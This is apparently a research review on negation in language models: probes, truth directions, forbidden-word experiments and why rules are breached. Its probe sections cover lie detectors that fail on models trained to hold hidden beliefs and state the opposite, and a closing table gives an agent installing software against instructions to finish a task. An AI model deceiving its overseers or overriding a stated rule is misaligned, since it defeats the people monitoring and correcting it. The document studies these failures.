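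ALiT had only a small effect on other abilities. The average score on four general tests fell by 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.7 for DPO and 0.1 for unlikelihood training. But the comparison covers only one model, and all six benchmarks use the same four forms of negation. The benchmarks therefore do not test whether ALiT helps with phrases like "an animal that is not a mammal".

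Training on a wider range of negative words may also help. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Training on negations like "unable" and "uncomfortable" raised the larger BERT model's accuracy on questions about paragraphs containing negation from 46.8% to 50.1%. Training on negations that are separate words, most commonly "not", raised it to only 48.3%. More training on "not" itself may not be the best remedy, although the gains were small and the largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters.

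### Are the two diagnoses compatible?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to attention heads that work against negation, and Yoon and colleagues to a correction that is too weak. These can be two descriptions of the same failure. The original answer wins when its support is greater than the correction, so reducing the support or increasing the correction can reverse the result. The success of either intervention therefore doesn't show whether the support was abnormally strong or the correction abnormally weak.

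The components may also overlap. When Gemma repeats "Madrid", head L31H13 still gives some attention to "Spain" and still promotes "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues would call this incomplete suppression, but the same head could look like a shortcut head in a blocking experiment. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, also finds that negation works partly by reducing attention to the subject of the question. It attributes failures to the several stages through which "not" must act on factual recall, rather than to a lack of information about "not".

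Blocking late attention corrected up to 38% of errors in one study, while removing what five heads took from words like "Spain" corrected about 5% in the other. The first intervention was much broader, other heads may have compensated for the five, and the studies used different models and prompts. Blocking all late attention in Gemma 3 12B on the questions where it repeated itself would show how much of the difference remains when the intervention is the same.

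### Larger models

Neither study examined the internals of a model with more than 12 billion parameters. Larger Gemma 3 models repeat the original answer less often, so the correction seems to become stronger relative to the support for that answer as model size increases. Commercial models still often repeat the original answer, but no one has measured whether they do so for the same reasons.

An intervention that works in one language model may not work in another. Halawi and colleagues switched off the late attention heads in models that had been given misleading examples. This improved GPT-J's accuracy by 10 points, but in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, accuracy went from 45.2% to 44.4%, a change within the margin of error.

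Both diagnoses also concern answers that a model gives without first reasoning in writing. Zhang and colleagues found that, with a plain prompt, larger models did worse on negated questions in three of four model families. When the prompt included worked examples with written reasoning, larger models did better in all four.

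## Do models represent the truth of a negated sentence as they do that of a plain one?

A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may still represent "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false. Researchers test this by giving models complete statements and looking for a difference between true and false ones in the residual stream. In models with about 8 billion parameters, "not" reverses this difference in early layers, but by the middle layers true statements look alike with or without it.

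### Probes and truth directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one vector from inside a model. Researchers record the residual stream at the end of each statement, usually at the full stop, and train the probe to tell true statements from false ones. Training produces a weight *w*ₖ for each number *h*ₖ in the vector. The probe's score for a new statement is

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ*h*ₖ

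and a positive score means "true". The weights define a line through the space of possible vectors. If true statements lie towards one end of this line and false ones towards the other, it is a truth direction.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe each statement's vector with two such directions:

vector ≈ *μ* + *τG* + *τpP*

Here *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p*, the polarity, is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction, *P* is a truth direction that depends on polarity, and *μ* is the average vector for statements of that topic and polarity. Suppose that *G* has length 1, *P* has length 2, and they are at right angles. After subtracting the average, four statements about Paris have these invented positions:

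| Statement | Along *G* | Along *P* | Score of a probe trained on plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The probe's weights, 1 and 2, point from the false plain statement to the true one. For "Paris is not in France", the score is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, so the probe wrongly classifies it as true. A probe that used only the position along *G* would classify all four statements correctly.

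Adding "not" leaves a statement's position along *P* unchanged. That position shows whether the statement would be true without "not", or perhaps only that the model associates Paris with France. For the general direction *G* to track truth, adding "not" has to raise the position along it for the statement that Paris is in Italy and lower it for the statement that Paris is in France. If *G* does this, it is evidence that the model has combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

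If *G* has length *g* and *P* has length *q*, the probe trained on plain statements gives a true negated statement a score of *g*² − *q*². On negated statements, the probe therefore works when *G* is longer, cannot separate true from false when the lengths are equal, and labels true statements false and false ones true when *P* is longer. All three outcomes occur in practice.

### The early failures

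Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on plain statements about other subjects classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37–41% of their negated versions. When the researchers added the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. The low accuracy was not due to the probes being too simple, since they were small neural networks, which can learn more complex patterns than linear probes.

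They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no true or false labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe to give the pair probabilities that sum to one, with one of them close to zero. The loss for a pair is

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

where *p*₊ is the probability for the plain statement and *p*₋ the one for its negation. A probe that outputs 1 for every plain statement and 0 for every negated one has a loss of zero without any information about truth. This is nearly what happened. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy was about 55%.

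*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) considers whether probes detect plausible text instead of truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B predicts "France", which would make the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe for plausible text would therefore also tend to label false negated statements as true and true ones as false. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe, and it did well on datasets where plausibility and truth coincided but worse than chance on some where they diverged.

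They also saw the relationship change with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned, as the sketch predicts if *P* starts out longer than *G* and ends up shorter. Training a probe on both kinds of statement improved its accuracy, mostly on other negated statements.

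### Two directions

Bürger and colleagues took statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, inserted "not" to make negated versions, and recorded the activations in layer 12 of LLaMA 3 8B. On topics left out of training, the general direction classified both kinds of statement well, while the polarity-dependent direction did well on plain statements but was wrong on nearly all negated ones. Two directions together accounted for just over 60% of the variation related to truth. The researchers found the same structure in Gemma 7B and LLaMA 2 13B.

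They built a lie detector called TTPD from the general direction and a separate direction for the presence of "not", which adjusts the threshold between true and false. They compared it with CCS and with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe:

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements on new topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
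| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Logistic regression matched TTPD on new topics, so training on negated statements seems to matter more for those topics than modelling polarity explicitly. The role-play result is based on 104 clear-cut replies that one of the researchers sorted by hand. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent and denies knowing of any bug problem in a house with termites. Lies are often denials, so a lie detector that handles negation wrongly could classify a lying agent as honest and vice versa.

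### Later tests of the two-direction account

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to plain statements ranked negated ones in almost completely reversed order. Its AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, was 0.981 on new plain facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order wrong gives 0. A general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If those two directions were equally long, *P* would be about 1.6 times as long as *G*.

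The general direction also works in a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.0 within both plain and negated statements for Qwen3-32B, read at layer 49.

More capable models may need the correction less. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones about the same facts. Out of six topics, the probes did better than chance on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. This is a weak test, since an AUC of 0.51 would pass.

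Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the choice of layer matters as well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated ones, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then rose in the middle layers. The balance between the two directions changed over the same range:

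| Layer | Truth-related variation along *P* | Truth-related variation along *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| 16 | declining | larger than along *P* |

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Layer 12, where the directions are equally strong, is also the only layer that Bao, Zhang and colleagues probed in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on a layer slightly later might have transferred to more topics, so part of the apparent effect of capability could come from the choice of layer.

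Zhou and colleagues suspect that this model's early layers merely add together the representations of "not" and the phrase it negates. The reversal in early layers also fits this idea, although the two studies read different positions.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds three directions in Llama-2, including one for the truth of the statement without "not" and one for whether "not" is present. The disagreement with Bürger and colleagues, who find two, is smaller than it seems, because they subtract the average difference between plain and negated statements before they look for truth directions. Also, describing the differences between the averages of four groups (plain or negated, true or false) never takes more than three directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) departs further from the original account. It trains separate directions for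 "true" and "false" and finds that they are not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean that a model represents a statement as false.

### More complex sentences

Truth directions transfer to some combinations of facts. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on single plain statements also worked on pairs joined by "and". Bao, Zhang and colleagues found that probes trained on plain and negated statements transferred to "and" and "or", but did worse with "or" on three topics. Probes had more trouble with counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", where performance dropped once the list had three cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

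None of these studies tested double negation, such as "It is not true that Paris is not in France". This sentence is true, and so is "Paris is in France", so a probe that ignores every "not" would classify it correctly by accident. A probe that reverses its output just once if a sentence contains any "not" would classify it incorrectly. A useful test would therefore include sentences with one, two and three negations.

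Most of the negated statements also follow a single template. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses more varied ones, written by language models, such as "Water contains no hydrogen atoms". Some contain no negative word, so a probe cannot rely on "not" to classify them. For example, "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon" is a contrary of the original claim about hydrogen and oxygen.

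The prompt around a statement can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the added text. A probe fitted to statements alone may therefore be unreliable when a user asks the model to check a claim.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

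Barez and colleagues give three reasons why a probe's high accuracy is not enough to show that a model uses a representation of truth: the probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth, later layers may never use what it detects, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices using an uncle who is always wrong. Reversing his predictions gives accurate forecasts, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them when he buys shares. Similarly, an engineer could take a probe trained on plain sentences and reverse its output whenever "not" appears. This might make the probe accurate without showing that the model represents negated statements correctly.

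Changing the activations is a better test. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements along a probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels them true as confidently as it does true statements. Logistic regression on plain statements about cities gave a direction that scored 0.13. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gave a direction that scored 0.77, even though the two probes were about equally accurate. Adding negated statements to the training data raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.85 respectively.

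There is also causal evidence that models represent polarity. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracts a negation direction from English sentences and applies it to examples in four languages. Across the models and languages tested, adding this direction flipped the polarity in 48 to 100% of cases, and removing it did so in 77 to 99%.

Results for the truth direction are mixed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a TTPD probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed instructions to answer incorrectly. Half of the paper's sets of statements were negated. The paper used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive.

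Longer versions of the two lists share more features. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% to 8.5%. The changes did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way.

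In other models, probes could identify truth along a direction, but intervening on that direction had no useful effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe for Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. In 25 cases where the model had suppressed the true answer, removing the probe's direction never restored it, while removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it in 11. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe identified the truth perfectly, but steering along its direction did not consistently change how often the model answered truthfully.

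### Reading a model's beliefs

A tool that reads beliefs from activations must therefore correctly judge types of sentence that were not in its training data, and interventions must show that the model uses what the tool reads. Negation is a good test of the first requirement because it reverses the truth of a statement while changing few of its words. It is not the only source of error, since probes have also picked up features such as text probability, writing style and deception-related scenarios in place of truth (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026).

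The truth of a statement also does not always match the honesty of the model that writes it, for instance when the model plays a character with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a truth probe based on the work of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger performed close to chance on such characters. Reading the vector at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, raised the probe's scores from about 0.6 to 0.9.

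Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors that read activations did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

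## Why does a model use a word it was told to avoid?

An instruction such as "Do not say Paris" puts "Paris" into the prompt. If the model writes the word anyway, the instruction may have lowered the word's probability too little, or it may have raised it, because a word often becomes more likely once a text has mentioned it. This effect is called priming.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked for both in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The first version of the study had several errors, including a probability measure that counted some spellings of a word twice. Rana has since corrected the code and repeated every experiment.

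### Semantic pressure

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___". They cover idioms, facts, common sense, short creative contexts and surreal sentences. Another language model answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where the model gave that word.

Qwen received each prompt in two forms. The plain form asks for exactly one English word. The other form adds an instruction, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". Semantic pressure is the probability that the model's answer to the plain form begins with the word that the other form forbids:

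*P*₀ = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) × *P*(the word ends after *v*)

Here *v* runs over the spellings of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". Suppose the model writes "Paris" with probability 0.90 and ends the word there 98% of the time, and writes "paris" with probability 0.04 and always ends the word there. The pressure is then 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.04 = 0.92.

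Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the forbidden word. A logistic curve fitted to these answers gives

violation rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

At a pressure of 0.1, the exponent is 2.95 − 0.276 = 2.674, so the rate is 1 / (1 + 14.5), or 6.5%. At 0.9, the exponent is 0.466 and the rate is 38.6%.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
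|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The observed rates in the top and bottom rows are more extreme than the curve's, probably because most prompts in those rows have a pressure close to 0 or 1, where the curve gives 5.0% and 45.3%. Pressure predicts the average rate in each row well, but individual prompts vary widely around that average.

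The instruction does make the model use the forbidden word less often. In the bottom row, it lowers the rate from more than 80% to 44%.

### Competition in the last layers

To study what happens inside the model, Rana classified a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the instruction contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The table shows how much the instruction changed the word's probability, on average:

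| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure of 0.8 or more | −0.90 (465 prompts) | −0.19 (438 prompts) |
| Pressure below 0.2 | −0.02 (942 prompts) | +0.41 (62 prompts) |

Some of the gap between the columns follows from the definition of failure, because a prompt can be a failure only if the word still has a high probability. Averaging each row over both outcomes avoids this problem. On these averages, the instruction lowers the word's probability by about 0.56 at high pressure and barely changes it at low pressure.

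Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability is almost zero until layer 22, then rises steeply through the final layer, 27. Without the instruction, the high-pressure failures and successes end at nearly the same probability, 0.94 and 0.93. With it, the failures end at 0.86 and the successes at 0.22. The two groups therefore differ in how the model responds to the instruction, not in how strongly it favors the word without it.

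Direct logit attribution gives the contributions of the last layer to the forbidden word's logit on these high-pressure prompts:

| Layer 27, with the instruction | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Rana describes a competition in which the MLPs push towards the word and attention pushes against it. The competition is uneven, since attention removes only about 1 logit whether the model uses the word or avoids it. Most of the difference between the two cases comes from the MLPs, which add 2.8 logits less when the model avoids the word.

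An MLP works on one position at a time, so attention must first have brought it information about the instruction. Attribution misses that step because it counts only direct effects, so its result doesn't make the MLP the source of the suppression. In Llama 2 7B, patching had mostly identified attention heads as the components that suppress a forbidden answer, but it also counts indirect effects.

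Rana also used patching, on 250 prompts, half of them failures and half successes. With the instruction in place, Rana took each layer in turn and replaced the residual stream after it, at the final position, with its value from the plain prompt. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01.

In successes, the replacement raised the probability by no more than 0.07 at any layer up to 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The last figure is expected, because replacing the stream after the final layer gives the answer to the plain prompt. The effect is small up to layer 25 evidently because the last two layers can still attend to the instruction at its earlier positions and restore most of the suppression.

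In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, and nearly all of this effect was present by layer 23. The instruction had made the word more likely on average in these prompts, and the increase reached the final position before the layers where most of the suppression occurs in successes. The sample overrepresents such increases because it contains equal numbers of failures from each range of pressure. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures had high pressure, where the instruction lowered the word's probability on average.

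None of this explains why the model suppresses "Paris" on one prompt but not an equally likely word on another. The reason may be that some prompts have a good alternative answer and others don't, though Rana does not test this. "Water freezes at zero degrees ___" can end with "centigrade" instead of "Celsius", but nothing else completes "Spill the ___" as well as "beans".

### Priming

Rana counts a prompt as primed if the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by any amount. By this definition, 27.2% of failures (170 prompts) and 12.8% of successes (about 240 prompts) were primed. Primed prompts therefore failed about 41% of the time, compared with about 22% for unprimed prompts. Priming is a risk factor, but most primed prompts still succeeded.

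Some of these increases may be noise, since the same prompt run in different batches typically gave probabilities that differed by 0.003. But noise cannot account for the average rise of 0.41 in the 62 low-pressure failures. The definition of failure also favors finding increases, because a word with a high probability under the instruction is more likely to have gained probability than lost it.

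Those 62 cases may involve more than repetition. In Rana's prompts, the forbidden word is always the intended answer, so the instruction reveals it. One surreal prompt asks for the missing word in "Spawn the oracle at the seam ___ the stairs forget their numbers". Even if a model would have been unlikely to produce "where" on its own, the instruction indicates that "where" fits. Forbidding an unrelated word and measuring whether its probability also rises would separate the effect of this hint from priming by mention alone.

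In another 39.9% of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the model from using it. In the remaining 32.9%, the instruction changed the probability little. Weak suppression is thus a more common cause of failure than priming.

The model's attention to the forbidden word was similar in failures and successes. At the position where the answer begins, the model gave the word about 1.1% of its attention in high-pressure failures and 1.2% in successes, and gave "Do not" 0.6% in both. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of all failures and 92.6% of successes, so this imbalance alone does not explain the failures.

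### "Ironic rebound" in nine models

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more, an effect called ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 small to GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Each of their 5,000 prompts names a topic, such as animals on a farm, and forbids a word, such as "sheep". Up to 1,024 tokens of filler follow. The filler is either text about the topic, grammatical text with little content, or repetition of what came before. The researchers then read off the probability of the forbidden word as the next token, without having the model write a reply. Their measure of rebound, in bits, is

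Δ = log₂ *p*(word after this much filler) − average log₂ *p*(word after the longest filler)

One bit is a doubling of the probability. Eight of the nine models showed a clear rebound soon after the instruction. In six of those eight, the total effect was larger with filler about the topic than with repetition.

The trouble lies in the baseline. Mann and colleagues treat the probability after the longest filler as the word's natural level, on the grounds that the instruction has by then lost most of its force. But this compares a word that the prompt has just named with the same word hundreds of tokens later. Language models often repeat recent words, so "Write about sheep" might produce the same pattern. The topic also recedes as the filler grows. With the invented probabilities below, the measure reports a rebound of 7 bits even though the instruction halves the word's probability at both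 distances:

| | No filler | Longest filler |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt forbids "sheep" | 1 in 64 | 1 in 8,192 |
| Prompt does not mention "sheep" | 1 in 32 | 1 in 4,096 |

Mann and colleagues define a second score that would show this by comparing the prompt that forbids the word with a matched prompt that lacks the instruction. They report no results for this score.

The effect also fades quickly, dropping to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the filler lengths in all eight models. Recency would produce this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that rebound intensifies with longer filler. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, were not trained to follow instructions, so a rise in the forbidden word in those models may be ordinary copying.

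GPT-OSS-20B is the exception. Its rebound was close to zero with two kinds of filler. With repetition, the score never rose above zero, so the forbidden word was no more likely just after the instruction than much later. GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and had one of the strongest effects, so size does not explain the difference. Mann and colleagues suggest the cause may be GPT-OSS-20B's architecture or its training on more synthetic data. The test format might also matter, because OpenAI trained this model to reason in writing before it answers, whereas the test measured its first prediction after lowercase text without punctuation.

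Despite the exception, GPT-OSS-20B does not reliably avoid forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), it played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. With reasoning switched off, it followed the rules on only 72.2% of the cards.

### Middle layers or late layers?

Mann and colleagues also switched off the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers one at a time and recorded how the forbidden word's logit changed. Fifteen to twenty heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in layers 0 to 7 mostly lowered the word's logit. The heads that lowered it most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. Heads from layer 20 onwards had little effect.

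The amplifiers lie around the middle of Llama, but Rana finds the competition in the last fifth of Qwen. Their methods explain at least part of the difference. Mann and colleagues tested only attention heads, so they could not have found a late MLP that promotes the word. Switching off a head also reveals its indirect effects, which attribution misses. A head in the middle could bring information about the forbidden word to a later position, and MLPs near the end could turn that information into a higher logit. This sequence fits Rana's finding that the increase in failures reaches the final position before the last few layers, but nobody has traced it within one model.

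*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* gives some evidence that the middle layers play a role. In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that Mann and colleagues examined, the ten heads whose attention to a concept rose most when the concept was prohibited were all in layers 8 to 15. That range includes both suppressors and amplifiers, so the extra attention could suppress the concept or amplify it.

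Mann and colleagues describe their result as an early attempt to obey, which the middle layers partly reverse. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not repeat it on prompts that mention the word without forbidding it. The amplifying heads may copy any recent word, whether or not the prompt forbids it.

### Mentioning a word without forbidding it

Rana's study also lacks this control. It compares a prompt that forbids the word with one that omits it, so both the presence of the word and the instruction to avoid it change at once. A third prompt could mention "Paris" neutrally, such as by noting that it has five letters. If the word's probability were 0.10 without a mention, 0.40 with a neutral mention and 0.25 with the prohibition, then naming the word would add 0.30 and forbidding it would remove 0.15. Rana's comparison would show only the net rise of 0.15, which could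 be misread as an effect of the prohibition itself.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* comes closer to such a control. It compares prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" with an added request to include a white bear, with an added order not to mention one, and with no addition. In Llama 3.1 8B's last layer, a probe trained to detect the concept gave average scores of 0.87 for the request, 0.85 for the prohibition and 0.26 for the prompt alone. The prohibition scored slightly lower than the request, whereas the strongest version of the white bear idea predicts that it would score higher. The probe read the positions that name the concept, so both high scores may reflect little more than the presence of the name.

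The paper reports that the forbidden words never appeared in the model's text, but this result excludes outputs that contained them. Of 408 outputs, 375 remained. If the other 33 all contained a forbidden word, the true rate was about 8%, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention the concept, so the prohibition made little difference.

The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept (similarity 0.285) than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it (0.273). The paper interprets this as leakage. But the similarity was even higher (0.297) when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, so adding any prohibition may shift the text in this way.

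### When obeying means a worse answer

Rana's prompts also make answering well conflict with following the rule. They ask for a one-word answer to a question with one clearly best answer, such as "Paris", and forbid that word, so a model can obey only by giving a worse answer. Some violations may therefore occur because answering well takes priority over the rule, rather than because the model is unable to suppress a word.

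Semantic pressure is also hard to interpret because a word with a pressure of 0.95, which the model strongly tends to produce, usually has no good substitute. The rise in violations from 5% to 44% could come from that tendency or from the lack of a substitute. Researchers could separate the two by comparing prompts of equal pressure, some where the word has an acceptable synonym and some where it doesn't.

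The game Taboo removes much of the conflict, because there are many ways to describe a word. Candussio and colleagues used 194 Italian cards, each with a word to describe and a list of forbidden words. The prompt also ruled out other words with the same root and limited the description to 30 words.

| | Forbidden words not listed | Forbidden words listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
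| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-OSS-20B followed the rules in 97.4% of its descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and its only remaining violations involved words related to them. If naming the words primed the model to use them, the prohibition far outweighed that effect.

The researchers also tried to make Gemma avoid the words without naming them. They found a sparse autoencoder feature for each forbidden word and pushed the residual stream away from those features as the model wrote. Only 55.7% of these descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than with an explicit prohibition. Steering of this kind is imprecise, so the result does not show that naming a word is harmless.

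The comparison with Rana's results is loose, since the models, languages and tasks all differ. But it suggests that a violation rate of 44% is specific to cases where the forbidden word is by far the best answer and the model has no chance to reason or rephrase.

### Telling a model not to think about a word

A prohibition can also concern what happens inside a model, not just what it writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, tested this in nine Claude models. The model is told to write a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and nothing else. It is also told either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence".

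Lindsey made a vector for aquariums by recording the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. He then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the residual stream at each token of the copied sentence. A high similarity means the model represents aquariums while writing about a clock.

In every model, the similarity was higher after "think" than after "don't think". The gap generally appeared in the second half of the network. In most models, the similarity after "don't think" was still above the baseline, which came from the vectors for unrelated words. Promising a reward or punishment for thinking about the word gave much the same results as the direct instructions.

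The experiment includes prompts that mention a word without giving an instruction about it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent, so a negative word near "aquariums" is not enough to produce the effect. However, Lindsey uses these prompts to compare positive and negative wordings and does not report whether "don't think" leaves a stronger trace than a plain mention.

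An active representation also doesn't have to reach the output. When models were told to think about aquariums, the representation of aquariums was still above the baseline in the final layer of the Claude 3 models, but it had faded by that layer in Claude Opus 4.1.

Lindsey's baseline can't show what the prohibition adds, because both prompts contain the word. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* repeats the experiment with a third prompt that never mentions it. The "think" effect reappears, but "don't think" is barely distinguishable from no mention. In one test, a separate network translated the model's internal vectors into descriptions, and a language model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word:

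| | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

When a model is told to avoid a word, a trace of the word remains, mostly as brief spikes at single tokens, but it is tiny compared with the effect of asking the model to "think" about the word. That effect was strongest at tokens such as "the" and "of", where the word could plausibly come next.

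*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* extends the test to 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. All represented the word more strongly after "think" than after "don't think", with no clear trend by model size. After "don't think", the similarity was close to the baseline, often slightly above it. Because even the smallest models show the gap, the researchers suspect a simple mechanism, which Lindsey had also proposed but nobody has yet traced. The instruction may mark the word as more or less worth attending to, and attention heads would then carry more or less of it to later positions.

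These experiments involve almost no semantic pressure, since a ticking clock has nothing to do with aquariums. They therefore provide little evidence about the high-pressure prompts on which Qwen failed most often. In a few cases, the sentence Gemma 3 27B had to copy involved the concept it was told to avoid, so the two instructions conflicted. Asked to copy "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" without thinking about bread, it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". It avoided the concept but failed to copy the sentence, which is the reverse of what Qwen does when it answers "Paris".

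## How well do prohibitions work in practice, and how should they be written?

Outside experiments, people rarely forbid a model from giving the best answer to a question. A company might tell a chatbot not to discuss competitors in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. A programmer might tell a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, never to touch a certain folder. A model that breaks such a rule may have misunderstood "not", but there are at least three other possible explanations.

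### Four reasons for a breach

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the negation | It takes "Never change a function without adding a comment" as a ban on comments | It wrongly sorts sample replies into allowed and forbidden, even when the prompt is short |
| A stronger tendency outweighs the rule | Told not to use bullet points, it still writes a long report as a list | It breaks the rule mostly where it would be most likely to do the forbidden thing anyway |
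| The instruction loses influence over a long text | It avoids bullet points in early replies but not in later ones | The same request succeeds soon after the rule or a reminder, and fails far from it |
| The model gives another goal priority | Told to finish a task and not to install software, it installs software | Its reasoning mentions the rule, and it complies once the prompt says which instruction comes first |

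These tests overlap because a reminder just before the request might restore a faded instruction, but it might also help the instruction override a strong habit or a competing goal. To check whether negation is the problem, researchers can compare prohibitions with requirements. If a model breaks "always" rules as often as "never" rules, the negation is probably not the main cause.

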